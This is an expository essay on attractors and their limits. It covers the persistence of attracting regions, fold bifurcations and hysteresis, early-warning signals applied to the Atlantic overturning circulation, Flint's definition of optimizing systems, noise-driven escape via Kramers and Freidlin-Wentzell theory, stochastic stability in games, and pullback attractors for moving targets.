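This argument uses only the velocity on the boundary, so the derivatives of the change need not be small. For example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000(x − 1)) to the velocity of the double-well system changes the velocity by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The fixed point at 1 becomes unstable, and two new attractors appear about 0.0003 on either side of it. Every trajectory that used to converge to 1 still ends up within 0.0003 of it, except those that start extremely close to 0.

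The margin m depends on the region we choose. For the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, the inward speeds at the two ends are 0.171 and 0.231, so convergence to within 0.1 of 1 survives any change that alters the velocity by less than 0.171. A wider interval can have a larger margin. The largest possible margin is 2/(3√3), about 0.385, which requires the left end to be at 1/√3, about 0.577, where x − x³ reaches its maximum.

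Starting points outside the region can leave the basin when the law changes. Subtracting 0.17 from the velocity keeps the attractor just inside the target, at about 0.90, but moves the edge of its basin from 0 to 0.175, so all starting points in between now go to the other well.

The flow on the rim of Andronov and Pontryagin's disc points inwards, so the disc is a region of this kind. It contains an attractor as long as that remains true, however much the pattern inside changes.

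### The fold

To see how a target disappears, add a parameter r to the double well:

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

The fixed points are the solutions of r = x³ − x. There are three of them when r lies between −0.385 and 0.385, and one when it lies outside that range. As r falls from 0, the right-hand attractor moves left and the unstable state moves right. At r = −2/(3√3) they meet at x = 1/√3 and cancel, which is called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. The left-hand attractor disappears in the same way at r = 2/(3√3). (If the coefficient of x also falls to zero, the two folds meet in a cusp.)

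Suppose r changes slowly enough for the state to keep up, first falling from 0.4 to −0.4 and then rising again:

| r | State while r falls | State while r rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.38 | 1.15 | −0.63 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | −1.09 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

Lowering r from −0.38 to −0.4 moves the state by 1.8. Raising r back to −0.38, or even to 0, does not reverse the jump, because the left-hand attractor also exists at those values and the state is in its basin. The state jumps back only when r passes 0.385. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

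r can cross the threshold briefly without any lasting effect. Just past the fold, the velocity near 0.577 is still very small, so the state passes slowly through the place where the attractor used to be. With r held at −0.4, a state that starts at 1 takes about 17 units of time to reach 0. If r returns to 0 before then, the state goes back to 1.

Researchers call an abrupt change of this kind tipping. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) distinguishes tipping at a bifurcation, tipping caused by noise while the law stays fixed, and tipping caused by a parameter that changes too fast but never reaches a bifurcation.

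### Slowing down as a warning

Close to the right-hand fold, write x = 1/√3 + u and let s be the amount by which r exceeds its critical value. Then

du/dt ≈ s − √3u²,

so the attractor is at u = √(s/√3), and small deviations from it shrink at the rate 2√(√3·s). This rate falls to zero at the fold, an effect called critical slowing down. The exact values for the double well are:

| r | Attractor | Distance to the edge of the basin | Rate of return | Variance under weak noise, relative to r = 0 |
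|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 2.3 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 10.5 |

Variance rises because the effects of random pushes last longer and add up. If α is the rate of return and σ the strength of the noise, the variance is σ²/(2α), and the correlation between two measurements a time Δt apart is e^(−αΔt). Both increase as α falls, so in principle we can detect an approaching fold without knowing the equations. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes how Held and Kleinen in 2004, and Livina and Lenton in 2007, looked for such slowing in climate data.

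The best evidence comes from models. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a full climate model until the overturning circulation collapsed. Rising variance and autocorrelation gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and the statistical significance of these signals varied with latitude.

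Records of real transitions are harder to interpret. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* found that the climate flickered, in extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years, more than a thousand years before the wet periods it studied ended. Flickering is a warning sign, but it is not the same as slowing down. In ecology, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), most studies of tipping still rely on models, and an extensive meta-analysis of field data rarely detected threshold responses. *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review, also describes the research as largely theoretical, because long, continuous records are scarce.

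Past collapses are also a biased test of the usual warning indicators. In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out that researchers usually choose historical cases because a collapse occurred. They simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance, with no approaching bifurcation, and found that the indicators gave false alarms unusually often. This makes sense because a system that noise has just carried out of its basin must have had a long run of pushes in one direction, which looks like slow recovery. In other work that year, they found that common indicators could have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

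Slowing down does not imply a fold either. In dx/dt = −αx + noise, gradually lowering α from 2 to 0.2 multiplies the variance by ten, but the system has no other attractor to move to.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The current also brings salt, which makes the northern water denser. If rain or meltwater dilutes the surface, less water sinks, less salt arrives and the circulation weakens further. In many models the AMOC has two stable states, one strong and one collapsed, and slowly adding fresh water pushes it past a fold bifurcation, where the strong state ceases to exist.

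Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to date the fold. Direct measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming. They assumed that this series X follows

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σ dB,

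where dB is random noise and λ rises at a constant speed towards its critical value, 0. Apart from the noise, this is the equation for u above, with A = √3, m = 1/√3 and λ = −s.

The fitted λ rose from −2.7 to zero over 133 years. The variance and correlation of the series had been above their earlier range since about 1970. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen concluded that a collapse would come around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. Their preprint had given 2057, with an interval from 2034 to 2128 and an approach of 110 years.

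They also calculated when a warning is possible. With 50 years of data, a rise in variance becomes detectable once λ passes about −1.2. Beyond about −0.4, a warning comes too late, because noise alone would be expected to tip the system within 50 years. If λ rises at the fitted speed, a warning is useful from about 59 to about 20 years before the critical date.

The forecast assumes that there is a fold ahead. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the case without one. They generated 10,000 series from a linear model that cannot tip, with a trend and with noise whose correlation grew over time. The Ditlevsens' method predicted a collapse date for every series. A simpler method, which extrapolates the correlation between successive measurements, correctly gave no date for only about a quarter of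 them.

Even for a system with a real fold, correlated noise made the Ditlevsens' method predict collapse too early. Measurement errors that shrank over time, as they have in ocean records, made it predict collapse too late. The assumption that λ changes at a constant speed is also doubtful. The logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration has risen roughly linearly, but it would continue to do so only under an extreme emissions scenario. When Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the data sets and methods for the AMOC, the predicted collapse dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. They claim only that past data cannot date the circulation's collapse, not that the circulation is safe.

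van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, avoided statistical extrapolation. They simulated a collapse in a full climate model and found a physical precursor, a minimum in the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggest to them that the circulation is on its way to tipping. The statistical signals in the same simulation depended on which interval they analysed.

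In 2025 and 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether the AMOC has weakened. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach opposing conclusions. Direct measurement will not settle this soon, because detecting a decline takes at least 29 to 67 years of data, according to an estimate cited in the review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*. That would mean waiting until some time between 2033 and 2071.

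According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, climate models agree that the AMOC will weaken until 2100. None of the latest-generation models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessed showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the panel has lowered its confidence in that finding.

In April 2026, Valentin Portmann and colleagues used observations to decide which models to trust and projected a slowdown of 43% to 59% by 2100, well above the average model's projection. In Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*, Laura Jackson of the UK Met Office calls it "still an open question" which projections are most likely. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf was more alarmed and told reporters that the risk of collapse now seemed to exceed 50%, according to *Κλιματικός συναγερμός* (2026) in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ.

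Even a large slowdown differs from a collapse. In the fold model, the attractor moves from 1 to about 0.58 before it disappears. Until then, returning r to its original value restores the state, but after the fold it does not. A Potsdam study from March 2026, which ΤΑ ΝΕΑ summarizes in *Κατάρρευση-σοκ* (2026), suggests that a circulation that collapsed at today's carbon dioxide levels would probably stay collapsed.

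But *Predicting tipping points* questions whether simulated collapses of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) are transitions between two stable states, since some might be long but temporary responses. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) reports that researchers in Utrecht suggest the speed of warming decides whether the circulation survives. If so, there may be no fixed threshold to forecast. The slowing of the AMOC is therefore some evidence that it is losing stability, but it is weak evidence about what the circulation will do next and no basis for predicting when it would collapse.

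### Moving a target and destroying it

In *The ground of optimization*, retargeting a robot gives it a new goal but leaves it working. Flint contrasts this with equally microscopic changes, such as a cut wire or a flipped bit in critical code, that stop the robot from working.

The fold system is a poor model of retargeting. When r falls a little, its attractor moves continuously, which does change the target. When r falls past −0.385, that attractor vanishes and the state moves to another attractor that already existed. This creates no new target, though an observer who saw only the state might think that somebody had given the system a new goal.

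In this system, the attractor is also easy to move only where the pull towards it is weak. Differentiating r = x³ − x shows that the attractor moves by 1/(3x² − 1) for each unit of r, and 3x² − 1 is the rate of return. A small change in r moves the attractor by half the size of that change at r = 0, and by more than five times its size at r = −0.38, near the fold.

A robot escapes this trade-off. Let m be the charge in a memory cell that stores a destination, and suppose the electronics amplify it by a factor G:

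dx/dt = k(Gm − x).

The target is Gm and the rate of return is k. If G is 1,000, changing m by 0.001 moves the target by one unit without changing the strength of the pull towards it. This does not contradict the persistence of attracting regions, because the change adds a large amount, k, to the velocity of x. Flint's "microscopic" refers to the physical size of the intervention, while the margin of a region refers to the size of the intervention's effect on the motion, which amplification can make large. Changing k is different, because once k falls to zero or below, no value of m gives the system a target.

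The same edit can move a system's target from some starting points and remove it from others. Flint imagines flipping a sign in the robot's code so that the robot takes the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. In his square-root program, the corresponding edit replaces the minus sign in the update step with a plus. Then 0, which used to separate the two basins, becomes an attractor for every start between −√2 and √2, and estimates outside that interval grow without limit. The edit moves the target from √2 to 0 for a program that starts at 1, and leaves a program that starts at 2 with no target.

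## How long can convergence last in a physical system?

In the double-well system, every positive starting state leads to 1, so the starting state cannot be recovered from the final one. A closed physical system cannot lose information in this way. Yet *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as "a physically closed system" that tends towards a small set of configurations, and taken literally, the two parts of this definition conflict.

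### Why a closed system has no attractors

Classical mechanics describes an isolated system by its positions q and momenta p. If H(q, p) is the energy, they follow Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The divergence of this motion is ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, which is zero. By Liouville's theorem, a cloud of states can stretch and fold, but its volume never changes. So, like the satellite, the system has no attractors in Conley's sense, except in trivial cases.

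Liouville's theorem also conflicts with the requirement that the target be smaller than its basin. Suppose every state in the basin has moved into the target by time T. By the theorem, these states still occupy the same volume as they did in the basin, so the target must be at least as large as the basin. This is true for any T, however short.

Flint's sealed chamber can still produce a house because his target includes every state with a house in it, whatever the air and the walls are doing. Suppose the chamber is ten metres across and the builders place 10,000 bricks to within a millimetre. This reduces the number of possible brick arrangements by a factor of about 10 to the power 120,000. But if the builders' food releases one megajoule of heat at room temperature, the number of possible arrangements of everything else rises by a factor of about 10 to the power 10²⁶. The target is smaller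 than the basin if we consider only the bricks, but vastly larger in the state space of the whole chamber.

If the state space also has a finite volume, the system does not even stay in the target. Let A be any region, and let W be the set of states in A that never return to A. The images of W at one-second intervals cannot overlap, because if two of them did, running the motion backwards would show some state in W returning to W, and therefore to A. The images all have the same volume, so infinitely many of them can fit in a finite space only if that volume is zero. Almost every state in A therefore returns to A. This is Poincaré's recurrence theorem, and the result about cycling players in zero-sum games relies on it. The theorem implies that an isolated, bounded, classical chamber would eventually return to a state very close to the one it was in before the house was built.

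Such returns can take a very long time. Mark Kac showed in 1947 that if a system visits every region in proportion to its volume, the average number of steps between visits to a region is 1 divided by that region's share of the total volume. If a box holds 100 gas molecules and we check it once a second, all 100 will be in the left half about once every 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, or 4 × 10²² years, which is roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

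Systems whose trajectories spread over the whole state space in this way are called ergodic. *Defining optimization* notes that the laws of physical systems are often ergodic even though we regularly see optimization in them. It suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

### Looking at only part of the system

Flint noticed a related problem. The power source in a sealed chamber eventually runs out, everything in the chamber decays, and "in this sense there are no optimizing systems at all". He does not think this is serious, since we describe thermostats without adding that they will not survive the heat death of the universe. He still suggests refining the definition, either by assuming an outside power source or by calling a system optimizing if it tends towards its target up to some time T.

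Requiring convergence only for a limited time avoids the problems of decay and recurrence, but Liouville's theorem applies at every moment. We can get around the theorem only by describing less than the whole state.

One way to describe a system coarsely is to divide its state space into cells and record only which cell it is in. Daniel C explains in a December 2025 Alignment Forum post how this turns a deterministic law into a random one. The probability of moving from one cell to another is the share of the first cell's volume that flows into the second. He assumes that this probability does not depend on how the system reached the first cell. If all cells are the same size, the shares arriving in each cell add up to 1 because the law preserves volume, just as the shares leaving it do. Our uncertainty about which cell the system is in therefore cannot fall. Coarse description alone explains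 why a gas fills its box, since the spread-out states take up nearly all the volume, but it does not explain convergence on a small target.

For that we have to look at a part of the system whose entropy can fall while the entropy of the rest rises. Suppose the part is a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the target is heads. A weighted coin that rocks until it settles heads up passes the information about its starting side to its surroundings as heat. A machine that measures the coin and turns it over when necessary also always produces heads, but it moves the uncertainty into its memory, which now records how the coin started. If the memory already contained a copy of the coin's state, the machine can set the coin to heads without adding entropy anywhere, because coin and memory together have one bit of uncertainty both before and after. Daniel C argues that these three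 are the only ways for an agent to optimize part of a reversible world.

A machine that keeps setting coins to heads has finite memory, so it must eventually erase its records, which releases heat. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) concludes that anything that reaches its goal repeatedly needs a supply of order and an outlet for disorder, a kind of metabolism. Heylighen similarly requires a goal-directed system to be far from equilibrium.

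Flint's outside power source supplies energy but does not remove heat. Ten builders give off about a kilowatt of heat, which would warm the air in a perfectly insulated chamber ten metres across by roughly 4°C an hour if the air absorbed all of it. The builders need a way to get rid of heat as much as they need food, so a chamber where they can keep a house in repair is not closed.

Samengo also argues that whether a system has a goal depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens a door between two chambers only when a gas molecule approaches from the right. The gas ends up in the left chamber wherever its molecules start. Its entropy falls, but the combined entropy of the gas and the demon's memory does not. So the process looks goal-directed only if the observer leaves the demon outside the boundary.

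She goes further and claims that we can ascribe a goal to any process in which a system's entropy falls. That would give a goal to a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature. Her account explains how convergence is compatible with reversible physics, but it doesn't resolve the problem raised by Bedau's example of a marble in a bowl.

### Friction comes with noise

A pendulum slows down because it runs into air molecules. The damped pendulum's equation replaces those molecules with a single friction term, which is why the pendulum can have an attractor although the pendulum and the air together cannot. But the molecules hit the pendulum unevenly, so the collisions that slow it when it is moving also jostle it when it is hanging still.

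The strengths of the two effects are linked. *Domain wall propagation and nucleation in a metastable two-level system* considers a variable u that moves down the slope of a free energy F while a random force η pushes it about:

du/dt = −Γ dF/du + η.

Γ sets how fast u responds to the slope. In thermal equilibrium the strength of the noise is 2ΓT, where T now stands for the temperature, because only noise of this strength gives the distribution e^(−F/T) that equilibrium requires. Above absolute zero, the noise vanishes only if Γ is zero, and then nothing pulls u towards a minimum.

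Deterministic chaos can also push a system out of its basin. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends the standard formula for escape times to systems in which fast chaotic variables take the place of random noise.

A disturbance that never exceeds 0.385 cannot move the double-well system from one well to the other, but Gaussian noise, however weak, eventually will. An attracting fixed point therefore does not remain attracting under noise, as *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) notes. The attractor becomes metastable, meaning the state stays near it for a long time but not forever.

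### How long the double well holds a state

With noise, the double-well system becomes

dx = (x − x³)dt + √(2ε) dW.

In each short time dt, the last term adds a random number with mean 0 and variance 2ε dt. The strength of the noise is ε, which corresponds to the temperature.

Let w(x) be the average time that a state starting at x takes to reach −1. During dt, x changes by (x − x³)dt on average, and its squared change averages 2ε dt. Expanding w to second order gives

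w(x) = dt + w(x) + (x − x³)w′(x)dt + εw″(x)dt.

Since x − x³ is minus the slope of V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, this simplifies to εw″ − V′w′ = −1. Its solution for a start at 1 is

w(1) = (1/ε) ∫₋₁¹ e^(V(z)/ε) ∫_z^∞ e^(−V(y)/ε) dy dz.

When ε is small, almost all of the outer integral comes from z near 0, the top of the hump, and almost all of the inner one from y near 1, the bottom of the well. Near 0, V is about −z²/2, and the hump contributes √(2πε). Near 1, V is about −1/4 + (y − 1)², and the well contributes √(πε)·e^(0.25/ε). Multiplying these together and dividing by ε gives

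w(1) ≈ √2·π·e^(0.25/ε) ≈ 4.44 e^(0.25/ε).

This is a case of a formula that Hendrik Kramers published in 1940. The exponent contains the height of the barrier, and the factor in front depends on how sharply V curves at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier. Berglund (2011) notes in *Kramers' law* that mathematicians did not fully prove the version for several variables until 2004.

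| Noise strength ε | Typical distance from 1 | Average time to reach −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 660 |
| 0.025 | 0.11 | 98,000 |
| 0.0125 | 0.08 | 2.2 billion |

(Evaluating the double integral numerically at ε = 0.05 gives about 730, so the formula is about 10% too low there. At ε = 0.025 the error is about 4%.)

Small deviations from 1, by comparison, shrink by a factor of e in half a unit of time. The time limit in Flint's refinement should lie between these two scales. At ε = 0.025, a T of 1,000 gives the system ample time to settle, and the chance that it leaves the well before then is about 1%. The refined definition therefore needs a probability as well as a time, and a target wide enough to contain the random fluctuations. At this noise level, the state is outside the target "within 0.1 of 1" more than a third of the time, even while it remains in the right-hand well.

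Berglund cites Martin Day's proof that, as the noise weakens, the chance of staying longer than s times the average escape time approaches e⁻ˢ. At ε = 0.05, where the average is 730, a state in the right-hand well has about an 87% chance of not having reached −1 after 100 units of time, and about a 6% chance after 2,000. A state that has already stayed for 2,000 units is no more likely to leave soon than one that has just arrived. These escapes lack the slowing down that precedes a fold, because neither the well nor the rate of return changes beforehand.

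A system can stay longer in the attractor to which it returns more slowly after a small deviation. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (Nolting and Abbott, 2015) studies a model of a lake that can settle at a low or a high concentration of phosphorus. Small deviations shrink at a rate of 0.90 in the low state and 0.80 in the high state, so the low state is more stable according to linearization. But the barrier to leaving the low state is 0.036, and the barrier to leaving the high state is 0.047. At the noise level used in a simulation, Kramers's formula gives about 40 units of time to leave the low state and 73 to leave the high state. These times are rough because the noise is not weak compared with the barriers, but the simulated lake did spend more time in the high state.

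### The cost of going against the flow

Kramers's formula depends on the height of a potential barrier, but most systems with several variables are not gradient systems, so they have no potential to define that height. In the late 1960s Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell found a replacement for it, starting from the probability that the system follows a given path.

Let f(x) be the velocity that the law of motion prescribes, and v the velocity along some other path. During dt the noise has to supply the difference, (v − f)dt. For Gaussian noise with variance 2ε dt, the probability density of this is proportional to e^(−|v − f|²dt/4ε). Pushes at different times are independent, so we multiply the factors for the whole path, as Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, explains. The result is roughly e^(−S/ε), with

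S = ¼ ∫ |v − f(x)|² dt.

S measures how far a path departs from the law, and is zero only when the path follows the law exactly. When ε is small, of all the paths to a given state, the one with the smallest S is overwhelmingly more likely than any other.

In a gradient system f = −∇V, and expanding the square gives

S = ¼ ∫ |v − ∇V|² dt + (rise in V).

The integral is zero if v = ∇V, which is the downhill motion run backwards. The minimum action for a climb from 1 to 0 in the double well is therefore exactly the height of the barrier, 0.25. Crossing at a constant speed of 1 has an action of about 0.39, which makes it roughly 300 times less likely at ε = 0.025. *Most probable escape paths in perturbed gradient systems* (2024) gives the general rule that the most likely escape path in a gradient system follows in reverse the trajectory from the saddle down to the attractor.

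For any system, the quasi-potential of a state is the minimum action over all paths to it from the attractor, of any duration, where a path's action measures how much noise is needed to follow it. Freidlin and Wentzell proved that the average time to leave a region around an attractor grows like e^(Q/ε), where Q is the lowest quasi-potential on the region's boundary. If there is a single lowest point, the system almost always leaves near it. The starting state doesn't affect the exponent, because the system settles near the attractor long before it escapes.

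In the spiral dx/dt = −x − y, dy/dt = x − y, the easiest escape path differs from the settling path run backwards. The quasi-potential, (x² + y²)/2, is the minimum action needed to reach the point (x, y) from the origin. The least-action path reverses the inward pull but keeps the rotation, so the state spirals out in the same direction as it spiralled in, while the reversed trajectory would turn the other way.

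The quasi-potential is also a Lyapunov function in this example, and unlike the others it is unique for a given kind of noise. The two variables that decay at the same rate have the Lyapunov function a₀x₀² + a₁x₁² for any positive a₀ and a₁. If the variance of the noise in x₁ is four times that in x₀, the quasi-potential is x₀²/2 + x₁²/8. The ratio of a₀ to a₁ is now 4, which reflects how strongly the surroundings disturb each variable, not how much each one matters to the system.

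Robert Maier and Daniel Stein introduced an instructive model in 1993, which Yan gives in a slightly modified form:

dx/dt = x − x³ − (β + 1)xy², dy/dt = −(1 + x²)y.

For every value of β, the attractors are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), their basins are the left and right halves of the plane, and small deviations from the attractors shrink at the rate 2. The straight path from (1, 0) to the saddle at (0, 0) always has an action of 0.25. Yan's calculations show that when β is above 3, a path that leaves the axis has a lower action. If noise moves y away from 0, the term −(β + 1)xy² pushes x towards the boundary between the basins, so less noise is needed to escape. Two versions of this system can therefore have identical attractors, basins and rates of return but hold a state for very different lengths of time, and Flint's definition would not distinguish them.

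The theory predicts only the exponent of the escape time. Yan warns that when the noise isn't extremely weak, a wide group of paths that need more forcing from the noise can be more likely than one narrow path that needs less. In simulations of a fluid between two sliding plates, the flow did not become turbulent by the path that needed the least forcing.

### Which attractor does noise favour?

Given enough time, a noisy system visits all of its attractors. If there are two, the ratio of time spent near the first to time spent near the second is roughly e^(D/ε), where D is the barrier to leaving the first minus the barrier to leaving the second. In the double well with a steady wind of 0.2 to the left, the barriers are about 0.48 for the left attractor and 0.08 for the right one. At ε = 0.05, the state spends only about 0.05% of its time on the right, although 45% of starting states between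 −2 and 2 lead there without noise.

With three or more attractors, the state may not spend most of its time at the one that is hardest to leave. Suppose the attractors are A, B and C, and the barrier is 1 from A to B, 2 from B to A, 3 from C to either of the others, and 5 from either of them to C. Visits to C last longest, for a time of order e^(3/ε). But the state moves between A and B for a time of order e^(5/ε) before it reaches C, and B is harder to leave than A, so the state spends most of its time at B. Yan gives a similar example with a variable on a circle.

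Attractors that keep a positive share of the time as the noise goes to zero are called stochastically stable. We first let time go to infinity with the noise fixed, and only then reduce the noise to zero. In the opposite order, the state would stay in whichever basin it started in. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) explains that in evolving populations, a state may repel every small invasion by mutants and still give way to a rare sequence of mutations.

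The idea entered game theory in 1990 with Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, which defined stability under continual random effects and showed that it differs from being an attractor. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) illustrates the mechanism with a two-player game. The players earn 8 each if both choose strategy 1 and 6 each if both choose strategy 2. If they choose differently, the one who chose strategy 1 earns nothing and the other earns 4. Each member of a population chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, but with a small probability e chooses the other strategy.

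Strategy 2 is the best reply when more than 40% of the others chose it. In a population of ten, it takes four simultaneous mutations to move everyone from strategy 1 to strategy 2, and seven to move them back. If e is 0.01, the move to strategy 2 takes about 500,000 periods on average, and the move back takes about 860 billion. The population therefore spends almost all its time at strategy 2, where everyone earns less.

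Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved that this happens generally in symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria. As mutations become rare, the population settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose strategy is the better reply to an opponent equally likely to choose either. Here strategy 2 earns an average of 5 against such an opponent and strategy 1 earns 4.

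These models favor the equilibrium with the larger basin, but only because the mutation rate is the same everywhere. Bergin and Lipman point out that players who all earn 8 have little reason to experiment. Suppose the mutation rate is e² while the population is in the basin of strategy 1 and e elsewhere. With e = 0.01, leaving strategy 1 takes about 48 trillion periods on average, over 50 times as long as leaving strategy 2, so the population spends about 98% of its time at strategy 1. In a large population, strategy 1 is favored whenever the exponent is above 3/2. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that any long-run outcome of the process without mutations is also the limit of a process with suitably chosen small mutation rates. We therefore can't tell which attractor vanishing noise selects unless we know how the noise depends on the state.

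The number of players can also change the long-run outcome. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* studies a model with random matching in which the equilibrium with the higher payoff is stochastically stable. But if the mutation rate stays fixed as the population grows, the players nearly always end up choosing the risk-dominant strategy.

A system may also never reach its long-run behavior. With 100 players and e = 0.01, the move from strategy 1 to strategy 2 requires 40 simultaneous mutations, and the average wait is about 10⁵² periods. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) showed that change is much faster when it can go through intermediate steady states. If the population of ten could settle in a steady state after two mutations and then needed only two more, the move would take hundreds of periods instead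 of half a million.

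## What does it mean to converge on a target that moves?

An average wait of 10⁵² periods is meaningful only if the rules stay the same for that long, and targets often move much sooner. People reset thermostats, and a warming climate shifts the habitat that a species depends on. When the target moves, the law of motion depends on time as well as on the state, dx/dt = f(t, x), and the ordinary definition of an attractor can fail because there may be no fixed set to approach. For example, a state that follows a target moving right without limit eventually leaves every bounded region.

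When the target moves, mathematicians let the attractor depend on time. It becomes a family of compact sets A(t), one for each time t, and the motion carries each set exactly onto the later ones. If we instead counted time as part of the state, as we did with the parameter a of the double-well system, the enlarged system would have no compact attractor, because time increases without bound.

### Forward and pullback attraction

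Under a fixed law, only the elapsed time matters. Under a changing law, the starting time matters too, so "after a long time" has two meanings. In forward attraction, the starting time s is fixed, and the distance from the state to the target A(t) goes to zero as t goes to infinity. In pullback attraction, the current time t is fixed, and the distance to A(t) goes to zero as s goes to minus infinity, that is, as the start moves further into the past. Huynh, Kloeden and Pötzsche (2022), in *Forward and pullback dynamics of nonautonomous integrodifference equations*, describe pullback attraction as a fixed target problem and forward attraction as a moving target problem.

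The equation dx/dt = 2tx separates the two. Its solution is

x(t) = x₀ exp(t² − s²).

Suppose trajectories start from x₀ = 1 at different times, and we compare their values at time 1. A trajectory that starts at time −2 has reached 0.05, one that starts at time −3 has reached 0.0003, and earlier starts give still smaller values, so 0 attracts in the pullback sense. But every trajectory that does not start at 0 eventually moves away from it. The one that starts at time −3 falls to 0.0001 at time 0, returns to 1 at time 3, and reaches about 1,100 at time 4. The law moves trajectories towards 0 before time 0 and away from it afterwards, and an early enough start makes the period of approach as long as we like.

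*A Lyapunov function for pullback attractors* pairs this equation with dx/dt = −2tx, which does the opposite. Every trajectory converges to 0 in the future, but 0 does not attract in the pullback sense. A trajectory that starts at 1 at time −3 reaches about 3,000 at time 1, and starting at 1 earlier gives an even larger value at time 1.

Pullback attractors also need an extra condition to be unique. Under dx/dt = 2tx, the point 0 is a pullback attractor, but so is the family of intervals from −exp(t²) to exp(t²), because it is invariant and contains 0 at every time. Kloeden, Pötzsche and Rasmussen (2011) exclude this family by requiring the attractor to stay within one bound for all times, while *Tracking nonautonomous attractors in singularly perturbed systems of ODEs* (2024) requires the smallest possible family.

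The survey *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) treats pullback attraction as the natural generalization of ordinary attraction, and the lack of forward attraction as its key drawback. Valero's *On forward attractors for nonautonomous dynamical systems* (2025) gives general conditions under which a pullback attractor is also a forward attractor, and considers in particular systems whose law approaches a fixed one over time.

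### A tracker and its lag

Suppose a target moves at a constant speed v and the state moves towards it at a rate proportional to the gap:

dx/dt = −k(x − vt).

The solutions are x(t) = vt − v/k + Ce⁻ᵏᵗ, where C depends on the initial state. The last term decays to zero, so the state's lag behind the target approaches v/k. To keep up, the state must move at speed v, and it does so only when the lag is v/k. With k = 2 and v = 1, the lag approaches 0.5.

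Any two trajectories of the tracker converge on each other, so each is a forward attractor, even one that is a million units from the target at time 0. The smallest pullback attractor is a single line, x = vt − v/k. *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (Maraldi, Dijkstra and Ghil, 2025) uses the same equation with different symbols to show the advantage of the pullback definition, although its formula for the line has a stray minus sign.

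*Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) gives the pullback attractor for a target that moves in any way. If the target's position at time τ is g(τ), then

x(t) = k ∫ e^(−k(t−τ)) g(τ) dτ,

where the integral runs over all times τ up to t. The state is an average of the target's past positions, and the weights fade at the rate k. The average age of these positions is 1/k, which explains the lag of v/k.

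Whether the tracker reaches its target depends on the tolerance. With a lag of 0.5, it never reaches the moving point vt, but it does get within 0.6 of it. The gap e = x − vt follows de/dt = −ke − v, so the target's motion acts like a constant disturbance of size v and produces a steady lag of v/k. Integral action, which corrects for accumulated error, therefore removes the lag behind a target moving at constant speed, though a steadily accelerating target still leaves a gap. A rule that included the target's speed, dx/dt = v − k(x − vt), would also remove the lag.

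A system can converge in the mathematical sense and still track its target very poorly. Maraldi and colleagues plot solutions of dx/dt = −0.3x + sin t, which we can read as a tracker with k = 0.3 and a target that swings between −3.33 and 3.33. Every trajectory converges to the same cycle in both the forward and the pullback sense. This cycle stays between −0.96 and 0.96 and lags the target by about a fifth of a period. The gap to the target grows as large as 3.2, almost the 3.33 it would reach if the state stayed at 0.

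### Noise as a moving law

Random forcing also makes a system's law change with time. Crauel and Flandoli (1994), in *Attractors for random dynamical systems*, note that white noise eventually pushes a system out of every bounded set, so no fixed bounded set can be invariant. They therefore apply one record of the noise to every starting state. As the starting time moves further into the past, the states at the present time approach a compact set, called the random attractor. This set depends on the record and moves as the noise continues.

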